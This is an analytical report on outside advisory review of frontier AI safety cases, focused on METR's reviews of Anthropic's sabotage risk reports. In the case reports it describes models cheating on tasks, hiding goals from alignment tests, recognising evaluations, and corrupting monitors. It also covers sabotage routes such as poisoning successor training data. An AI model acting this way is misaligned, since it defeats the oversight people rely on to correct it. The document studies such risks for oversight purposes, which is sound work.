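# Independent advisory review of frontier AI developers' safety cases, and the revisions that follow

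## What is reviewed, who reviews it, and what powers they have

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write documents arguing that the risk from a given model is acceptably low. Some show these documents to outside experts and invite criticism. This review is advisory when the experts cannot block the decision that the document supports. Much of the public record concerns one reviewer, the nonprofit METR, and one developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Whether such criticism improves the documents depends on what the reviewers see, what they may do with it, and how improvement is defined.

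### The documents

Most of this writing is modelled on the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in energy, petrochemicals and transport adopted safety cases after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of checking a design against fixed rules. The author bears the burden of proof, so the reader assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

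Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: objectives, scope, arguments and evidence. The objectives define what counts as safe enough, such as a maximum yearly probability of a disaster. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access to the model and for how long. The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence supports those claims.

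A risk report, in which a developer assesses the risks its models pose and the safeguards against them, works much like a safety case. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's own safety policy. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, has the same structure of claims and subclaims. One claim is that the model could not undermine the tests of its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend). The sections under that claim cover the model's unreliability at complex tasks and its awareness of being tested.

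An impact assessment sets out the expected effects of a planned law, project or system before a decision is made on it. It covers costs and benefits as well as dangers, and its author need not argue that anything is safe. Governments have reviewed many of these assessments, which makes them a useful comparison for the review of AI safety cases, which is still new.

An invented case shows how the parts of a safety case fit together. A developer wants to sell access to a model, Alder, over the internet. The top claim is that this release gives criminals no meaningful help in breaking into the control systems of a water utility. Two subclaims carry it:

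- Alder cannot carry out such a break-in, or lead an unskilled person through one. In 40 simulated attacks it never got past the second of six stages.
- No cheap improvement will change this within six months. With better tools and ten times as many attempts, Alder reached the third stage once.

The scope is access through the developer's own servers, for six months.

According to Buhl and colleagues, a reviewer should check here whether the subclaims, if true, imply the top claim, and whether the evidence supports the subclaims. Alder's safety case fails the first check. Both subclaims could be true and the top claim still false, because a skilled gang might need Alder only to speed up its work. The objection that 40 simulations is a small sample is less serious.

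In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR grades its objections by this kind of difference. An objection is minor if it is very unlikely to change the key conclusion, significant if it casts meaningful doubt on a claim but the key conclusion still holds, and critical if it is likely to affect that conclusion. The point about the skilled gang would probably be critical, and the point about sample size would probably be minor or significant.

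### A review cycle

In principle, the developer writes the safety case, someone reviews it, and a decision-maker receives it. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report took more than these three steps.

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of its report, including the passages it proposed to redact from the public version. The team also received a draft critique by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team. They asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, in a shared chat channel and in comments on the document, and some questions led to several rounds of messages. On 25 February they sent Anthropic a draft review with a list of graded objections. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR updated its review and on 4 March submitted both versions of the review for Anthropic to check for confidential material. On 12 March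 METR (2026) published the two versions side by side. Anthropic had not yet updated the public report to match the revised draft.

The previous summer's pilot had used other ways to obtain private evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that the reviewers sent Anthropic to confirm or deny. These included that no training had silently reduced a dangerous capability, and that the model had not been penalized for writing out reasoning about deception, which might have taught it to hide such reasoning. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had managed only one interview by publication. It also assessed the redactions, including whether any hidden passage bore on its disagreements with the report.

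This kind of access lets a reviewer examine claims that the public cannot, but not verify all of them. For example, METR could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much its models' effective compute had grown.

In the 2026 cycle, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks when METR reached its conclusion, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident without that record of use. The review came too late to change the launch, but it could still change the report, the safeguards or the next release.

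### Other kinds of outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts third-party assessments by function. In confirmation, an assessor checks the developer's own work and can rerun its tests (replication), examine whether the tests measure what they should (methodology review), or trace the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion (holistic review). In robustness assessments, outsiders apply their own methods, including attempts to break safeguards. In supplementation, they lend the developer expertise or staff that it lacks.

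Advisory review of a safety case is mostly holistic review, with some methodology review. The Forum acknowledges that in holistic review, judgements vary by reviewer, documents describe the intended design rather than the running system, and the result holds only for the time of the review. However, its categories follow the needs of its member firms and do not distinguish reviewers who can publish an objection from those who cannot.

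Model testing produces evidence, and advisory reviewers judge what that evidence proves. The same people can do both. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found new vulnerabilities. This tested a safeguard and did not involve reviewing a safety case. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model shortly before release miss dangers that arise while the company is already using it internally. It also points out that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor working inside a company with access close to an employee's. Even so,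 test scores could hardly show, for example, that a company monitors only a tenth of a model's use.

Compliance reviews, the subject of *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, have a narrower aim. They check whether a company follows its own safety framework, the organisation-wide policy for assessing and reducing risk. A company could pass one with a framework that is too weak. Buhl and colleagues require more of a safety case, whose author must explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

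An outsider can also write its own risk assessment, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers developers' internal use of AI. The outsider then chooses the questions and has to make the case itself. There is no developer's draft to revise, so the assessment can affect the developer only in other ways.

### The range of powers

The weakest reviewer gives private advice. Only the developer and the reviewer know what the advice was and whether it changed anything.

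A reviewer with somewhat more power can publish its review if the developer agrees. METR worked under this arrangement in March 2026, when Anthropic had a contractual right to veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and the only redaction was METR's rewording of one minor issue to reveal less about training. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was also subject to a veto, and reports no redactions and no changed conclusions. METR has also published disagreement with Anthropic, finding in May 2026 that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research and development (METR, 2026).

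A veto may have an effect even if it is never used, since a reviewer who expects one may soften their criticism, and outsiders would find that hard to detect. Under the March arrangement, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, which made the review harder to suppress entirely because its disappearance would have been noticeable.

Some reviewers may also publish their findings without the developer's permission. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that the team has six members and needs no prior approval to publish, though material such as customer data and certain details of model architecture may be redacted. According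 to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch, METR may also describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. The same article describes three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and may publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier.

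Reviewers in the higher of these tiers have more access and more freedom to publish, but the two are separate, and neither gives reviewers power over the release. An embedded evaluator may see nearly everything a company's own risk team sees and still be unable to stop a launch.

A duty to respond is stronger in another way, because the author must answer each objection by either changing the document or giving reasons for leaving it alone. The author can still refuse to make a change, but the refusal is recorded, and others can judge it if the answers are public. Anthropic answered METR's questions in the spring of 2026, but METR mentions no obligation to answer every objection in the final list in its account of that process.

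Advisory reviewers lack the strongest power, a veto over release. Buhl and colleagues note that regulators in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail must approve a safety case before granting a licence to build or operate. They also suggest that developers and regulators could set up provisional bodies that first give advice and later gain the power to decide, because reviewers need practice before anyone should rely on their judgement.

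### Measuring improvement

A review can lead to a better-argued report without making the system safer. In its March 2026 review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but found significant issues in the reasoning behind that conclusion. Fixing the reasoning would have improved the report without changing the conclusion or making the model safer.

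It is also hard to know what the developer would have done without the outside reviewer. Anthropic's internal team was criticising the same report as METR, so some corrections might have come anyway. Experience in older industries doesn't settle whether safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues find little empirical evidence that they do, although practitioners mostly think so, and critics have long complained that they give false assurance.

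The simplest measure is the number of issues removed between a first and a second review. METR lists two significant and six minor issues that it dropped after Anthropic's revision. But issues can be dropped for different reasons. The developer may have softened the claim. If Alder's developer replaces "no meaningful help" with "limited help", the objection about the skilled gang no longer applies, even though the gang is just as dangerous. The developer may also have answered the objection privately. METR had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused AI safety research tasks less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause in private, and METR dropped the issue although the report did not contain the explanation. Or the developer may have fixed the problem. In another case, Anthropic first told METR privately that the model had scored low on a test of rare, deliberate failures,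 and then added information to the report.

Only the corrected report gives a public reader more information. A count of objections also gives trivial and serious ones equal weight, and the second review can include new issues, as METR warned about its own totals in 2025. A count also misses some effects of review, such as corrections that start with a question before anyone has recorded an objection. During that pilot, a request for details led Anthropic to discover that its first answer about training pressure on the model's written reasoning might have been wrong, and Anthropic revised parts of the report.

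The adoption rate is the share of a reviewer's recommendations that the author carries out. It suits reviewers who issue numbered requests, but a reviewer who asks only for small changes, such as clearer sentences, will score well. Partial compliance is also hard to count. METR recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10% of use to nearly all of it, and someone would have to decide whether 40% counts as adoption. The rate also depends on when the count takes place, because some recommendations, such as new experiments on hidden reasoning, may take longer than one review cycle.

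Depth of revision measures how far a change reaches: wording, new evidence or analysis, safeguards, or the decision itself. This measure comes closer to what matters, but applying it requires seeing both drafts, and developers usually publish only one. A small correction in an important place can also rank too low on this scale. Anthropic reported that 0 of 16 surveyed staff thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR objected that five of them had first answered more positively and had changed their answers after the company followed up with them. Adding that history would count only as a change of wording, the shallowest kind, but it would alter how much weight a careful reader gives the survey.

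Later accuracy, meaning whether the conclusion turns out to be true, is the hardest test to apply, though it sounds like the best. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit of acceptable risk at a yearly probability of one in ten million for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the true probability were a thousand times higher, one in ten thousand, there would still be about a 99.9% chance of a decade without such an event, and the unsafe system would then have the same record as a safe one. The developer would probably have replaced the model long before the decade ended.

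Subclaims are easier to check than the claim about catastrophe, if the author states them as predictions. METR complained in March that the Opus 4.6 report contained few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. Testers could settle such a prediction within weeks, but they may never observe anything that settles the claim about catastrophe.

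## Theory: why a reviewer who cannot block a release might still change the document

A developer can ignore an advisory reviewer, so any influence the reviewer has must come from something other than the power to block a release. Economists have studied similar situations for decades, mostly involving salesmen, certifiers and company boards. Their models help explain when advice works, though none was about AI.

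### How advice takes effect

Sometimes the reviewer finds a mistake that the author missed. Take Alder again, the invented model whose developer claims that it gives criminals no meaningful help against a water utility. If its safety case cites test results from an older version of the model, a reviewer who compares the dates will notice. The developer will probably correct this without pressure, because it wants to base its own decision on the right numbers. For this to happen, the reviewer needs enough access and time to find such mistakes, and both sides must agree that they are mistakes.

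Authors may also take more care because they know a review is coming. The improvement then happens before the reviewer sees anything, so comparing the drafts from before and after the review will not reveal it. In the extreme case, the reviewer finds nothing to object to and the review looks useless. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, modelled a related effect in markets. A certifier who improves buyers' information gives the seller more reason to make a good product, though quality still falls short of the level that fully informed buyers would get.

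This extra care may depend on whether the author knows in advance what counts as bad work. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, point out that a manager knows embezzlement is wrong, so closer monitoring makes him behave better. But an employee who has to search for a good project may search less if his boss is likely to overrule him. In their model, his return on extra effort is (1 − E)b, where b is the benefit to him of getting his preferred project and E is the chance that the boss knows enough to choose for herself. If E rises from 20% to 60%, the return halves, from 0.8b to 0.4b.

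Applied to safety cases, this suggests that authors who expect a review are more careful about familiar faults, such as miscounted tests. They could also search less hard for dangers that nobody has listed. This second effect should be weaker when reviewers are only advisory, because they cannot overrule anyone.

Publication gives a developer more reason to answer a reviewer's objections, because customers, employees and journalists can read them. The developer has this reason as soon as it expects publication, so a reviewer may get a correction without ever publishing the original complaint.

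The review can also inform someone who does have power over the release, such as a board, a regulator or a large customer. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a proposal does best to accept the advice of a better-informed subordinate, as long as their interests are not too far apart. Suppose a board has a 20% chance of understanding a release well enough to judge it alone, and its adviser has a 60% chance. The adviser then has real authority in 48% of cases (0.8 × 0.6), even without a vote.

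However, the developer's own staff are usually the best informed, so they start with most of the real authority. An outside reviewer gains some of it by telling the board what the staff left out. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nothing happens by default when neither party is informed, but a company with a launch date will probably launch.

### When a developer fixes an issue

A simple rule combines these effects. The developer fixes an issue when

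C < V + p × L

where C is the cost of the fix, including any delay, and V is the value of the fix to the developer even if no outsider ever hears of the issue. The chance that outsiders learn of the issue if it stays unresolved is p, and L is the developer's loss if they do. A reviewer who finds an error gives the developer something to apply the rule to. Publication raises p, and a reader with power over the company raises L.

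Suppose a reviewer of Alder's safety case raises three issues. The summary gives the number of simulated attacks as 400 instead of 40. The document contains no analysis of whether Alder would speed up the work of a skilled gang. The filter that should refuse requests for help with break-ins fails when a user splits the request into two messages. Repairing the filter would take six weeks and delay the launch. All the numbers below are invented. Each of the last three columns gives V + p × L for one level of disclosure, followed by the developer's choice.

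| Issue | C | V | L | Private advice (p = 5%) | Publication veto (p = 30%) | Free publication (p = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording error | $1,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $2,250: fix | $3,500: fix | $6,500: fix |
| Missing analysis | $200,000 | $80,000 | $600,000 | $110,000: leave | $260,000: fix | $620,000: fix |
| Faulty filter | $20 million | $4 million | $10 million | $4.5 million: leave | $7 million: leave | $13 million: leave |

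The developer corrects the wording under any terms. It adds the missing analysis once the probability of exposure, p, passes 20%, so that revision depends on disclosure. It doesn't fix the filter even if exposure is certain, because the $14 million it would lose from exposure is less than the $20 million cost of the fix.

A larger L can change whether the developer repairs the filter. If the water regulator reads the review and would bar utilities from buying Alder, L might rise to $40 million. The developer then repairs the filter under free publication, where V + p × L is $40 million, but not under a publication veto, where the sum is $16 million.

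An earlier review might achieve more than either change. If the reviewer had found the fault three months before launch, engineers could have repaired it alongside other work for, say, $3 million. The fix itself is worth more than that, so private advice would have been enough.

The rule counts harm to other people only where it causes the developer a loss. If the faulty filter carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that costs the public $100 billion, the expected harm is $100 million. A $20 million repair is worthwhile for society, but the developer in the table still declines it. The developer may also find it cheaper to soften a claim than to fix the problem behind it.

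If a reviewer with a release veto is certain to block the launch until the filter works, the developer repairs it at once, since waiting only adds delay. A veto that the reviewer seldom uses has much less effect. Suppose the developer sees a 10% chance of a block, which would add $10 million of further delay. Leaving publicity aside, repairing the filter now costs $16 million, net of the repair's own value. Waiting costs $2.6 million on average, because it carries a 10% chance of paying both the $16 million and the extra $10 million. The developer repairs the filter straight away only if it puts the chance of a block above about 62%.

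Veto holders also have reasons to reserve the veto for major issues. Aghion and Tirole describe bosses who build a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important questions, to avoid stifling initiative. A reviewer who did the same would stop a launch over the filter but probably not over the missing analysis, where publication would have more effect than a veto.

A veto could reduce what the reviewer sees. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from his boss's withholds information that would help her investigate, because she might use it to overrule him. An agent she cannot overrule gains from keeping her informed. By the same reasoning, a developer might show its files to an adviser but withhold them from a reviewer who could block the release. A regulator can counter this by refusing a licence until it receives the files.

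A late review is still a problem even if it is published or the reviewer has a veto. Aghion and Tirole find that more urgent decisions get more cursory checks and are more likely to be approved automatically. Their example is the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they aren't involved until they receive it.

### What outsiders infer from silence

Outsiders can draw conclusions from silence, so a publication veto may not make suppression easy. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller who knows how many apples are in a closed box that holds up to 100. The seller may be vague but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. A seller who says nothing gets the price of an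 empty box. The seller's best strategy is therefore to disclose everything, even if no law requires it.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of evidence. Buyers who can tell that he is withholding something assume that it is bad, so he withholds nothing. If this held for AI developers, a publication veto would hardly matter, because everyone would assume that a suppressed review was damning.

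Milgrom himself describes the assumption behind this argument as extreme, since buyers must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders may not know that a review took place. Redactions are even harder to interpret, because a passage on how to attack a water utility should stay secret whether or not it embarrasses the developer. Readers therefore cannot assume the worst about every redaction, so a developer can remove an embarrassing passage along with the dangerous ones without it standing out. METR has given outsiders some of the missing information by stating that a review was under way and by commenting on whether redacted passages mattered to its disagreements.

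Disclosure also fails when readers have too little time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only k pieces of evidence, and in one equilibrium the salesman shows the k most favourable. If Alder's developer has 30 test results and its board reads five, the board sees the best five. The board can infer only that the other 25 are no better than the worst of these, while an adviser who reads all 30 can tell it how bad they are.

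Grossman's result requires claims that buyers can check cheaply, such as the weight of a diamond, and not claims like a doctor's to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. When quality is too expensive to check, he shows that a seller can offer a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down. A developer could hardly offer a warranty against a catastrophe, which might cost more than the company is worth. Outsiders then have to rely on people with the access and expertise to examine the developer's claim, and judge how far to trust them.

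### Advisers with interests of their own

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that *Good News and Bad News* and Grossman's paper use models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. That assumption fits a reviewer who points to a miscounted test, but it fits an overall judgement such as "the risk is very low" less well, because the listener cannot check it.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied this kind of uncheckable advice in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A better-informed sender reports to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the advice is more informative when the two have more similar preferences.

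An invented example shows why a developer can't rely on exact scores from a reviewer who wants more precaution than it does. Suppose the reviewer knows how dangerous Alder is on a scale from 0 to 100, while the developer knows only that every value is equally likely. The developer wants a level of precaution equal to the danger, and the reviewer wants 10 points more. If the developer took exact scores at face value, the reviewer would report 60 when the truth was 50. The developer would learn to subtract 10, and the reviewer would then start adding more.

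A coarser report can still be credible. The reviewer says "low" for any danger below 30 and "high" for anything above, and the developer responds with the midpoints of those ranges, 15 and 65. At a danger of exactly 30, the reviewer wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so she has no reason to misreport dangers above or below 30. If she and the developer disagreed by only 2 points instead of 10, the report could have up to five grades. If they disagreed by 25 points or more, the developer would learn nothing from it.

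Developers have a respectable reason to pick sympathetic reviewers, whose private advice may be more useful to them. But a sympathetic reviewer's approval gives the public only weak evidence that a model is safe, much weaker than approval from a known critic.

Telling the public about a reviewer's incentives has limited benefits. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, decision-makers partly discounted biased recommendations, and disclosing the expert's incentives could improve communication but did not ensure unbiased advice.

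Reviewers who depend on fees from the companies they assess have another reason to disclose little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in some markets a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard. Sellers will pay for even this limited certificate if buyers assume the worst about the quality of uncertified products, so the certifier can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. *Coarse Grades* cites Underwriters Laboratory as a certifier that awards a pass or fail label, and notes that such certifiers typically keep the exact test results confidential.

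The comparison with AI reviewers is loose, because METR publishes detailed objections, not just a pass mark. But even an unpaid reviewer may depend on the developer for access and future invitations, and if developers choose their reviewers, competition could push reviewers towards leniency. An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when someone other than the audited company assigns and pays pollution auditors.

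### How review could do harm

Some critics think the safety case itself is a source of problems. Leveson (2016), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, notes that regulators differ greatly in how they decide that a risk is acceptable and what evidence they require. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes her as probably the most prominent critic of safety cases, and the first problem it lists from her work is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached.

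This could happen with Alder. A team that has to show the model is harmless would run 40 attacks, see them fail and stop, while one that has to show it is dangerous would try pairing it with an experienced hacker. Both teams could report their results honestly and leave readers with very different impressions.

Reviewers may notice the confirmation bias in a safety case, or they may come to share it. In an exchange between Rae and Ladkin (2014) on a mailing list for safety engineers, Rae summarised Leveson's worry that a safety case draws the regulator into the presenters' way of thinking, when the regulator should act as an adversary. An advisory reviewer who starts from the developer's draft runs the same risk, because she may check every step of the argument and never think of a danger that the draft leaves out. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that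 research has shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

Ladkin asked in reply why, if the bias is such a big problem, assessors of civil aircraft do not suffer badly from it. A contributor to another thread on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, had seen companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both civil aerospace and safety-case rules, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors handled them. These are experienced people's impressions rather than measurements, and assessors would find it hard to notice a bias they share.

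Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that some criticisms of safety cases rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers only ever produce them at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. The objection about timing may be stronger for frontier AI, where Opus 4.6 was already in public use when METR finished its review.

Another danger is that writing about safety displaces work on safety. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it so. Review could make this worse if authors spend their time satisfying the reviewer, or it could help if the reviewer asks for tests and repairs instead of more prose. The outcome may depend on the surrounding regulatory culture, since *How Do Practitioners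 Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) includes reliance on that culture among the published criticisms of safety cases.

False assurance arises when people trust a reviewed document more than the review justifies. Suppose that 20 of every 100 safety cases contain a serious flaw, and that a reviewer catches half of the flaws and raises no false alarms. Of the 90 that pass, 10 are still flawed, or about 11%. A board that tolerates at most a 5% chance of a serious flaw should hold back all 90 models. If it treats a clean review as proof of safety, it releases all 90, including the 10 with flawed safety cases. Without the review, it would have put the chance of a serious flaw at 20% and released none of the models.

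Few boards are likely to be that strict, though. A board that would have launched all 100 models regardless releases 20 flawed ones without a review and 10 with a review, provided that the developer repairs what the reviewer finds. So the argument about false assurance depends largely on what the decision-maker would have done without a review, and companies racing to release models would often have launched.

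Review may also weaken authors' sense of responsibility for the risk, if the risk team leaves errors for internal critics to find and the critics leave them for outside reviewers. Aghion and Tirole model a similar problem among several owners of a project. Each gets only a share of the benefit from checking it, so each checks less, and total oversight can fall. They also describe a case in which extra checkers improve oversight, because each can easily check a little but would find it very hard to do more. Outside reviewers with different expertise may fit this second case better. Publishing the review of the first draft beside the review of the final one, as METR did in March 2026, also gives authors a reason not to submit careless work.

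### Predictions

These arguments make several predictions that evidence could contradict:

- Developers should correct cheap errors at much the same rate whether or not the review is public. Publication should matter most for fixes of middling cost, such as a missing analysis.
- Changes to safeguards or to the release decision should be rare under advisory review. They should be more common where the review came early, or where a regulator or major customer was going to read it.
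- If authors take more care in advance, first drafts should contain fewer familiar faults when the authors expect a review. A drop in objections from one report to the next would be weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have become more lenient.
- Reviewers whom the developer chooses and pays should raise fewer serious objections to the same document than reviewers whom someone else assigns.
- If Leveson is right about the mindset of reviewers, those who list possible dangers before opening the safety case should find more omissions than those who read it first.
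- If false assurance is a real problem, readers who know that a document has passed review should be more confident in it and worse at spotting a flaw that the reviewer missed.

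## Case reports: METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, draft by draft

METR has reviewed three Anthropic documents for which outsiders can compare its objections before and after revision: the pilot sabotage report of summer 2025, the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026, and the section on automated research in Anthropic's broader Risk Report of the same month. Each time, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low and dropped some objections after Anthropic changed the text or said it would.

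| Review | Significant issues, before | Significant issues, after | Minor issues, before | Minor issues, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report (October 2025) | 6 | 3 | 17 | 9 |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report (March 2026) | 8 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| Automated research section (May 2026) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

METR graded no issue critical in any of these reviews. The "before" figures for the pilot are METR's own totals for an earlier version of its review. The other figures come from counting the entries in METR's lists, excluding issues it marked as resolved in private.

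The three rows do not measure quite the same thing. In the pilot, the total fell by 11, but some of the 12 remaining issues were new, so Anthropic must have settled more than 11. In the automated research review, the "after" figures assume changes that Anthropic had not yet made.

### The pilot report of summer 2025

The pilot report covered Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had already deployed. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, said this was the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

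Anthropic's three main claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks even when told to, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted between conversations. Anthropic then went through nine routes to a catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and argued that Opus 4 added little risk on any of them.

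METR began its official review on 20 August 2025, assessed a version it received on 26 October, and dated its review 28 October. It had the unredacted report, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to place Opus 4 below its threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about tests of an early version of the model. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or the work behind it. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage.

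A few METR staff had commented informally on earlier drafts before August. The totals exclude any resulting corrections, so they may understate the effect of outside criticism.

Three significant issues remained in October:

- A model might pursue bad goals without ever writing about them in its reasoning, so clean reasoning was weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed.
- The model might recognise alignment tests as tests and behave better in them, again without writing this down.
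- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data, which depends on the precautions in place.

METR asked about training pressure on the model's written reasoning, and Anthropic revised parts of the report in response, which made it more accurate. METR also cited that pressure in its objection to the report. This strengthened the objection, because even limited pressure could have taught the model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning.

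METR originally proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure of this kind. By October, Anthropic had suggested steps in that direction for future models, and METR called this promising. No other revision recorded in the three reviews came closer to changing how Anthropic builds its models, but this one was still a plan.

METR also recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted information about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7. In the public version, Anthropic then stated that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, a measure of training computation that accounts for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic did not publish the estimate itself, which METR thought appropriate.

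### The sabotage report on Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanied the model, gives 10 February as the sabotage report's publication date. METR received its unredacted copy, which it calls a draft, on 11 February. METR therefore reviewed the report after it was first published, whereas in the pilot Anthropic revised the report before publishing it.

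The argument now had four claims. Anthropic held that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and consistent goals, that its tests had found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. The fourth claim was that the model could not reason secretly or carry out long plans well enough to do serious harm under the existing safeguards.

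METR had two main disagreements with this. First, it doubted that the alignment tests were sensitive enough, because they relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which the model might recognise, and had missed some mild misbehaviour that other people had seen. While measuring the model's abilities, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. Second, METR thought Anthropic had too little evidence of what the model could not do. That evidence came mainly from a survey of 16 employees.

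After Anthropic's revision of 3 March, METR removed two significant issues, one of which concerned the claim about training. Anthropic had looked mainly at reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results, and METR replied that harmful goals could also arise in earlier stages of training. After the revision, METR rated the reasoning behind the training claim sufficient and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree".

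Of the 15 claims rated in METR's tables, only the claim about training has a different rating in the March version than in the February version. METR was still uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from the tests, and it still had its two main disagreements. Anthropic had addressed about a third of the objections, mostly the ones that mattered least to METR's overall judgement.

METR had asked Anthropic to state which capabilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in a testable form. In March, METR took this off its list of issues but kept its complaint about the lack of falsifiable predictions in its summary. METR does not explain the difference, but perhaps Anthropic had said more about the capabilities without making many predictions.

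The count also leaves out some progress. Anthropic had argued that a misaligned model could influence other copies of itself only through plain-text channels, which people or software monitor. METR objected that a text might look harmless to people and still affect a model, and that it might also corrupt the monitoring model. The March review keeps only the point about the monitor. Anthropic seems to have answered half of the objection, but the objection still counts as one minor issue.

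Before finishing its first review, METR dropped three minor issues and downgraded one significant issue to minor because of answers it received privately. One of the dropped issues was about whether the model wrote about its decisions to cheat. Without these changes, the review would have listed 26 issues (9 significant and 17 minor) instead of 23.

METR's review also made public some facts that Anthropic's February report had left out. Anthropic had used Opus 4.5 to scan its reinforcement learning exercises for incentives to seek power. It scored each exercise from 0 to 100, and none scored above 18. Anthropic wrote that the scan had failed on "a small minority" of exercises. METR disclosed that it had failed on 4%, and that Anthropic had done a basic human check of those exercises.

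Something similar happened with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Both versions of the review include this issue, so the count shows no improvement, but readers of the review now know to distrust the score.

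### The section on automated research

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered several dangers besides sabotage, including the risk that a model might automate research and so speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. METR began reviewing the section on this risk on 6 March. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, then submitted an original and an updated version on 27 April. Anthropic had given METR a private supplement with an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of AI research, and the questions from the staff survey.

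The argument is that Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research because it cannot replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic treats AI research, the field it understands best, as an early sign of what models can do in other fields. The conclusion is that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field is very low.

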